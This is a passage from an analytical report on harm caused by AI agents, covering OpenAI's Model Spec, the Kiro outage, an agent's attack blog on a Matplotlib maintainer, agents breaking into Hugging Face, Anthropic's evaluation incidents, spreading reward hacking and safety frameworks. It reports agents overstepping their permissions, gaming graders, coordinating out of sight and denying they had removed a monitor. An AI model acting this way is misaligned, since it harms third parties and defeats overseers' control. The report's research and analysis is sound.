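OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a published description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use judgement in situations those instructions don't cover. It does not want them to bring in aims of their own in those situations. An earlier post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, explains that even benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

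*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that deals with this most directly, in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. One is a model that follows instructions only literally, which is least useful in the cases its user did not foresee. The other is a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which replaces the user's judgement with its own. As a compromise, OpenAI allows the model to raise things the user might regret, such as sending an angry email, but not to act on its prediction of the user's eventual decision as if the user had already made it.

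In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new Model Spec with the previous version, OpenAI counts it as a violation to go straight to the order, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, because that gives it too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait. The example is fairly easy, since asking takes almost no effort. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on the difficult cases.

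The rules on side effects have more to do with harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model needs explicit and specific permission before it imposes a burden on the user well beyond what the request implies, or affects other people in ways that exceed social norms. OpenAI also wants the model to keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. On the shared drive, "free up space" would not count as specific permission to delete colleagues' files, so a model that followed the Spec would ask first. Mowshowitz notes another added rule, that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. This would cover the agent that emails an outsider and persuades them to do what the agent may not do itself.

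OpenAI also moved the side-effects rule from the "root" level, which no instruction can override, to the "user" level, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes little practical difference, because users could already grant permission. That argument is persuasive when the side effects burden only the user, who can reasonably accept them, but less so when they harm third parties, whom nobody has asked. OpenAI's other limits on harm still apply in those cases.

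The intent of people other than the user also counts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. If a shop's developer tells its assistant to recommend expensive brands and the customer asks only for "some cheese", the assistant follows the developer's instruction when choosing a brand, and the customer may end up with a purchase that someone else chose.

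All of this describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Constantin adds that a week earlier, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### The Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. According to a summary by the technology news site GeekWire, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025, and that Kiro decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this was one of two recent outages in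 which engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In an unusually sharp published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that an engineer working by hand, or using a tool without AI, could have caused the same problem. Amazon said the interruption was brief, prompted no customer enquiries and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

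A spokesperson also told the technology publication The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action by default, and that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that an account can take on) with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon has a stake in that description because it sells Kiro and had set a goal of 80% weekly use among its staff. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily judge their motives.

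The two accounts are largely compatible. If Amazon is right about the role, Kiro did only what the engineer's account was permitted to do. That supports the permission version of the equivalence claim, at least if A means the permissions on record. Amazon's reply also gives the ability version some support, because an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command.

But Amazon's reply does not address whether the engineer wanted the environment deleted, so it leaves the choice version open. A script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that step into it, and an engineer working by hand has to decide to delete it. According to the newspaper, Kiro made that decision. Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal way to fix a test system, which may be why an agent would consider it, but few engineers would choose it for a service that customers were using.

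What the engineer saw before the deletion is unknown. If Kiro displayed the deletion and the engineer approved it, the engineer chose it in some sense, perhaps without reading closely, but if the engineer had switched approvals off, nobody chose it. Amazon's statements describe the default setting, not the one in use that day. The senior employee's remark suggests that no one intervened, but it is a single anonymous comment about two incidents.

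"Coincidence" is therefore too strong. Either a narrower role, which would have blocked the deletion, or a more cautious plan would have prevented the outage. The role is easier for a company to fix, but Amazon's new safeguards go beyond permissions. They include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, and a reviewer can catch an action that is permitted but that no colleague would want.

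### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An agent whose owner was unknown, and which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code, the agent researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him in February 2026. Shambaugh regards the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

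The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes Shambaugh's account of what the operator disclosed. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, and had its own accounts and models from several providers. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, blog frequently about its work, and check for replies on a schedule it managed itself.

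After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says that when the agent reported negative feedback, they told it only that it "should act more professional".

The operator also released a file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. What the file labelled the only real rule was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. Taken literally, the only real rule forbade the attack, but the agent resolved the conflict between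 its instructions by fighting back.

Nobody can be sure the operator is telling the truth. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The evidence for the first explanation is that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break, its long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and their style differed from the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, released no activity logs, and could have messaged the agent at any point during those hours. The odds are also the judgement of one person, who is well informed but was the victim.

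If the first explanation is right, the case is a good counterexample to the choice version. The operator could have written and published a hostile blog post without an agent or special permission, but had not decided to. Shambaugh says the attack may have been a predictable result of negligence, but negligence is different from choice, though a court may hold someone responsible for either.

The operator's later conduct is harder to excuse. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the reason remains unclear. The operator may not have chosen the attack, but leaving the agent running after the attack had drawn wide attention was a choice. Some of the harm that followed could therefore count as chosen, even if the publication of the post does not.

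The personality file also makes it hard to establish what the operator wanted. The file ended with an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator does not know when the lines about not backing down and championing free speech were added. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some lines and the agent others. If so, the agent may have been inferring its user's wishes partly from text it had written.

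### Measuring how often agents overstep

The Kiro and MJ Rathbun cases show that agents can do things their users did not choose, but not how often this happens. To measure that, a tester needs many runs of known tasks and a record of every action. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a related test, OpenAI's suite for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec, which at that time covered honesty, conflicting instructions, writing style and much else. An overall score would not show how often a model oversteps, because a better result on style could offset a worse one on side effects.

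A more direct test would give the agent a task that invites an extra step. For example, the tester might ask it to correct one customer's address in a database where the same customer appears twice, and see whether it deletes the second record unasked. This measures how often the agent oversteps. In a matched version, the user says the agent may remove duplicates, and the tester measures how often it raises a false alarm by stopping to ask about something the user has already allowed. Both rates are necessary because an agent that asks about everything never oversteps but is almost useless.

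In Mellafe Zuvic's test, a stranger's hidden text urged the models to take the forbidden action, so the test did not measure harm that comes from inferring a user's intent. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude checks in do not separate useful questions from false alarms.

Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. If an agent oversteps in none of 300 runs, its true rate of overstepping could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day would see about ten oversteps a day.

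False alarms also limit how much a company can achieve by monitoring agents while they work. Suppose an agent oversteps in one task in 1,000, and an automated monitor catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 2% of the other tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it would catch 90 of the 100 oversteps and raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about 4% of its warnings would be real. Staff who investigated the warnings would soon expect to find nothing. Restricting the monitor to deletions, payments and messages to outsiders would help, because it would have fewer harmless actions to flag.

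Even a large test will give misleading results if the agent behaves differently during testing. OpenAI addresses this in its new Spec by instructing models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless explicitly told otherwise. According to 日本時事新聞, the company's reason is that consistent behaviour in training, testing and use makes it possible to measure safety properly. The same rule might have made PocketOS's agent more careful. The case of the removed safety monitor is a good reason for testers to rely on logs rather than the agent's own account of what it did.

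### When a vague goal changes what the user chooses

The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating can change W itself, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* says that behaviour in this game, where a false report could earn a participant more, reliably reflects real dishonesty, from fare dodging to unethical sales tactics. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine, which they could instruct in one of three ways:

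| How the participant gave instructions | What a dishonest participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine; reported the roll personally | State a false number | About 95% |
| Wrote rules for the machine | Specify the false number for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose data to train the machine | Pick the records of a player who had cheated sometimes or always | Lower than without a machine |
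| Set a goal on a dial | Turn the dial away from accuracy and towards profit | About 15% |

Participants were least honest when they could give the machine vague instructions. Someone writing rules has to state the lie, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", while someone turning a dial towards profit never mentions a false number and can think of the result as the machine's doing. The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that the effect held whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

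Instructions in ordinary language can be vague in the same way. One participant told the machine to do what it thought was right and then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes this as an example of inviting cheating without asking for it. A sales manager might do much the same by telling an agent to raise the renewal rate and never asking how.

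An invented example shows why a hint can appeal to a user who would not order an agent to lie. Suppose the lie is worth $10 to the user, but ordering it would feel as bad as losing $15, so the user doesn't. If a vague hint feels only as bad as losing $2, and the agent acts on the hint 80% of the time, hinting is worth 0.8 × $10 − $2 = $6. With a human assistant who acted on it 30% of the time, hinting would be worth only $1. The user's choice therefore depends partly on how readily the agent complies.

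In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, machines complied with instructions to cheat more readily than human agents did. People who wrote their instructions in ordinary language did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans. At the study's rates of compliance, if 300 people in 1,000 gave an instruction to cheat fully, human agents would carry out between 75 and 120 of them, while language models given the same instructions would carry out between 180 and 285.

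These results make the choice version ambiguous, because a user might choose something with an agent that they would not choose without one. The participant who would not have been too sad about earning more probably welcomed the lie, so they would choose it with an agent, but they might well have reported the rolls honestly if they had done it themselves. The equivalence claim compares an agent with what its user would do without it, so the right baseline is what the user would choose without an agent. If this participant would have reported honestly, the agent added harm by that standard, and did so without misreading its user.

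Better inference of intent would not solve this problem and could make it worse. A model that understood the participant's hint perfectly would know that the participant wanted it to cheat. The safeguard has to come from elsewhere, such as OpenAI's requirement of explicit and specific permission for unusual harm to others. If an agent asks the sales manager whether it may misstate the cancellation fee, the manager has to say yes or no, which puts the manager in roughly the position of the participants who wrote rules, most of whom were honest. Some managers would still say yes, so the agent also needs to be willing to refuse.

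Explicit prohibitions reduced compliance in the experiments but usually did not eliminate it. They worked best when they banned the specific lie. A user hoping for that lie has no reason to ban it, and a provider writing rules for millions of users cannot name every lie in advance.

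## Agents that broke into systems no one told them to enter

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Their instructions, too, explicitly prohibited this, since they allowed only one method of attack on one assigned program. The case is unusually well documented because both companies published accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read what the agents had written while they worked.

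### The task and what the agents reached

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the test ran without the company's usual system prompts, automatic review of risky actions and monitoring of the models' reasoning. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, with no internet access.

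METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and they obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13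 hours. OpenAI had not asked the agents to do any of this, and Hugging Face had not authorised it.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an autonomous agent system drove the attack "end to end". The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

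The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's staff found the agents after an alert about unusual activity on the company's own network, and on 20 July they connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and added a week later that the agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* notes that the day before the 21 July disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to GitHub.

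### Why the agents went looking elsewhere

In its August account, OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

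(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join in. OpenAI's training had probably encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward from the automatic grader.

The discussion began when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that joined the resulting message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

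Most of the agents were looking for information about how OpenAI would grade their answers. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their codes at once, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

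Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and another that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A third hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The third agent called this "GO authorization" and went ahead, although the agent that posted it had no authority over Hugging Face's systems.

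Some agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." But METR found that such doubts rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents on the board before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack. A handful considered alerting a person, but none tried.

These notes are better evidence than the explanation PocketOS got from its agent, because the agents wrote them before or while they acted. METR's wider findings are less certain. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR says it cannot rule out that those agents misled it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says it disclosed every important redaction.

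### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations in six runs. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

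As at OpenAI, the models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a machine, and they ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic told them that their environment was a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

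| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A security company's credentials and some of its systems, after publishing malicious software that 15 real systems ran | Suspected the internet was real, then talked itself out of it |
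| Internal research model (one run) | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

An agent can conclude from weak evidence that its environment is staged. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then took the computers' date, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the scene, and it never reconsidered.

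Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, and rightly warns against concluding much from three unrelated scenarios. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the research model, which stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that the systems belonged to a real company.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often a model with a live connection would do the same, because many of those runs may have had no working connection.

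### Permission, ability and choice

OpenAI both provided the agents and used them, since they were carrying out its test. Its permissions, A, did not cover Hugging Face's private systems, so the permission version of the equivalence claim fails, more clearly than in the PocketOS case, where the company owned the database that its agent deleted.

The intrusion also shows a problem with the earlier formula for an agent's reach, R = (A ∩ S) ∪ P ∪ C. C, which is what the agent can do with any other credentials it gets hold of, grew during the task. An engineer who checked for stray credentials before the test would have found none for Hugging Face. The agents found their first ones on the public internet, used them to get more, and posted them for others to use, so one agent's discovery could extend the reach of hundreds.

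The choice version also fails, because OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could solve the tasks, and it describes the intrusion as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The ability version may still hold, because OpenAI employs security specialists and could have hired more. Some of them might have managed the same intrusion, though probably not as quickly. But Hugging Face was protected from OpenAI's engineers because they had no wish to break in and a good deal to lose if they did, not because they lacked the skill. Neither restraint applied to the agents. For a user with no security staff, the ability version would also fail.

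Anthropic's cases give a similar result for different reasons. Anthropic had no permission to enter the three organisations' systems, but its staff could almost certainly have broken into them, since the models used basic techniques such as trying weak passwords. The choice version is less straightforward, because Anthropic asked its models to break into something and did not say where to stop. The models mostly understood what Anthropic wanted but were wrong about where they were. Inferring its intent better would not have corrected that mistake, but a list of permitted targets might have. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

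### Tests without safeguards, and human failure

These results may not apply to the agents ordinary users run, because OpenAI had removed protections that its customers get and had told the agents to hack. The company reports that its production software and system prompt can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also says its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

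That is a large reduction, but the number of agents matters too. A hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and they would have had fewer others to learn from or recruit, so the attack might never have got going. But in METR's timeline, a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials, and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

An agent can start looking for a way into a system because an ordinary task is blocked, even if no one told it to hack. In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal service to get them, and failed. Five days later, another agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. Neither agent had the production safeguards, so these incidents do not show that customers' agents behave the same way.

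In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, law professor Klonick (2026) objects to "rogue AI" accounts of the incident, arguing that they benefit OpenAI because a story about models too capable to contain also advertises the models. Klonick thinks the evidence points to an ordinary company that cut corners, disabling its own safeguards, misconfiguring its containment and exposing a third party to harm, with no outside oversight. Klonick recommends incident reporting, independent audits and liability rules, and thinks a legal power to shut models down addresses the wrong problem.

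Much of what OpenAI published a month later supports this. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded an internal service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

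Klonick's conclusion that "someone left the door open" fits Anthropic's case, which became public the day after the essay, better than it fits OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, so "misconfigured" only partly explains what happened. Still, OpenAI chose to run thousands of persistent agents without monitoring their reasoning.

None of this makes the equivalence claim true. If a kennel leaves its gate open and a dog bites a passer-by, the kennel is at fault, but nobody concludes that its owner could have done as much harm without the dog. Whoever is legally responsible for these intrusions, a company's negligence and actions by an agent that nobody chose can both cause the same harm.

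### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents influenced one another, but it had no comparison group, so each agent might have attacked on its own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of influence directly in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so any correct program failed it. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by writing code aimed at the faulty test to make it pass.

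Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted.

Some of that gap could arise because certain problems are easier to cheat on, which would lead to both more cheats in the record and more cheating by agents that read it. To avoid this, Vaid also ran experiments with planted cheats. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when the record contained no accepted cheats and in 86% when it contained one. The rate for GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, rose from 17% to 58%.

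Catching the cheats only partly prevented more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, while a rejected cheat still shows them how.

To test how far cheating could spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

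Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. About 80% of Vaid's agents also ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem.

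The main consequence for the equivalence claim concerns pₓ(a), the probability of a harmful action in the earlier formula for expected harm. In these experiments, that probability depended heavily on what the agent had just read, whereas the formula treats it as a fact about the agent. A company that tested such an agent alone would expect about 70 cheats in 1,000 tasks, but it might get 940 if the agent then worked from a record containing an accepted cheat.

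A cheat could also spread between agents that belong to different users. Vaid lists code repositories as one way a cheat could spread, and many companies' agents read and write to the same public repositories. This is an extrapolation, since all of Vaid's agents worked for one experimenter and all the agents on the message board worked for OpenAI. But there is no obvious reason an agent would be less influenced by a stranger's code than by a teammate's.

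Honest agents can limit the spread of cheating if they warn others early. When one posted a warning about a cheat that nobody had yet labelled, 20% of the agents who saw both the cheat and the warning cheated. When the automatic check had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. This is practical for a company that runs the whole team of agents, but not for a user whose agent builds on work that someone else has already accepted.

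## How safety frameworks count harm by users and harm by agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, while the agents in Anthropic's threat report followed the instructions of data thieves. The leading AI companies plan for both kinds of harm in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protections. OpenAI's 2023 white paper by Shavit and colleagues discussed the two together, but it recommended practices and set no thresholds. The current frameworks mostly separate them, with one group of thresholds for misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, and another for harm that no user directs.

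### Whose misuse, and compared with what

Like an uplift trial, a misuse threshold has to specify a user and a baseline. The current safety frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU law. OpenAI also keeps a separate *Preparedness Framework* for its own decisions.

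| Company | Harmful user | Baseline | Harm that no user directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: people with "basic technical backgrounds". New weapons: a well-funded team | New weapons: a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons: "low to medium resourced actors". Cyberattacks: no particular user | No generative AI | "Stealth and Situational Awareness" |
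| OpenAI (*Frontier Governance Framework*) | Known weapons: novices with a basic relevant background. Cyberattacks: small organisations | Known weapons: the tools available in 2021 | "Loss of control" |

"Weapons" here means chemical and biological weapons, and for Google DeepMind also radiological and nuclear ones.

Tying the baseline to the past prevents risk from building up unnoticed. Suppose 2% of novices could complete some dangerous task without AI, and each new model adds four percentage points. If a company set its threshold at a gain of ten points and compared each model only with the one before, no model would ever cross it. The third model would cross it if the company measured from the original 2%, because the total gain would be 12 points.

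When the companies decide whether to release a model, however, they may consider what other models are currently available. Google DeepMind may take into account that another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, in which case releasing its own adds little risk. Anthropic calls this "marginal risk analysis". The reasoning is sound for a single release, but two companies with similar models could each cite the other's model, and neither release would count as adding much risk. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, and by requiring approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if the marginal argument plays a major role.

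A similar worry about competitors has made Anthropic's policy less binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

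The kind of user a threshold assumes matters as much as the baseline. A threshold written for novices would miss the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's threat report, whose members already had the skill and gained mainly in scale. OpenAI's second cyber tier covers that kind of gain, since it includes models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though they are the harm with the best evidence of real misuse. The company reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with others elsewhere, which is a defensible choice of scope.

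A company's own staff can be harmful users too. At its highest threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would constrain even a developer's chief executive. Google DeepMind currently thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough.

### Harm that no user directs

All three companies define this second kind of harm largely in terms of control and concealment.

Anthropic's threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic expects this risk to matter most inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors. Google DeepMind has lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches one of them if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight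 well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

OpenAI defines loss of control as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition covers a model that evades the controls of a developer or user, or that autonomously does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list of crimes does not include breaking into a computer, although an intruder who takes something might be committing theft. OpenAI's three tiers range from a model that deceives only when heavily prompted to one that evades human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory.

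An agent can do serious damage without showing any of these signs. The one that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed wrongly about the result, but it did not hide what it had done, and there is no evidence that it resisted being stopped. The thresholds mainly cover what a model could do if it turned against its overseers, so they are a poor measure of how often it oversteps while trying to help. Google DeepMind and Anthropic consider a model's behavioural tendencies later, when they assess the remaining risk.

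The timing of reviews is another weakness. Google DeepMind requires its review of misalignment risk before a public release or a high-risk internal one, but not before "further development". Read literally, this rule would exempt a test of an unreleased model, like the one OpenAI was running in July.

OpenAI has since changed its approach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework. It now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity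 it monitors. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### A threshold that does not depend on the user

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks partly combines harm by users and harm by agents. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could create new routes. Under the cyberattack threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

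This definition describes what the model can do, regardless of who is directing it or whether they mean harm. It does not mention a novice, an expert or a baseline year. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. When OpenAI first suspected this in August, it tested its safeguards against misuse more heavily and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, so one judgment about ability led to protection against both users and the model.

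That seems a better design than two separate lists, and OpenAI may already have partly adopted it at the lower level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that a High cyber rating "probably" requires safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company. But the *Preparedness Framework* treats long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research categories, for which OpenAI is still developing tests.

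### What falls between the two

Let M be the number of harmful users, and suppose an agent raises each one's chance of success from p₀ to p₁. Let N be the number of tasks that honest users give the agent, and u the chance that it does serious, unrequested harm in any one of them. The number of harmful events the agent adds is then

M × (p₁ − p₀) + N × u

If agents raise the chance of success for 1,000 harmful users from 1% to 4%, the first term is 30 additional successful attacks. If agents also carry out ten million honest tasks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, the second term is 10 serious harms. A framework that counted only uplift would miss those 10, because no malicious user gained anything, while one that counted only autonomous harm would miss the 30 attacks in which an agent correctly followed a harmful user's instructions.

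The two terms can also move in opposite directions. If further training makes the agent follow instructions more closely, unrequested harms might fall from 10 to 5 while harmful users' success rate rises to 5%, resulting in 40 successful attacks. Total harms would then rise from 40 to 45, even though measuring only the agent's obedience would show an improvement.

Four invented cases show where the thresholds fit badly. Each involves a payments network and does $2 billion of damage, so that none drops out merely for being too small:

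1. A fraudster who cannot hack tells an agent to break into the network and empty its accounts. The agent does exactly that.
2. An engineer at the network asks an agent to clear a backlog of failed transfers. The agent's login cannot reach them, so it uses an administrator's password that it found in a log file, and it corrupts the ledger. It reports truthfully what it did.
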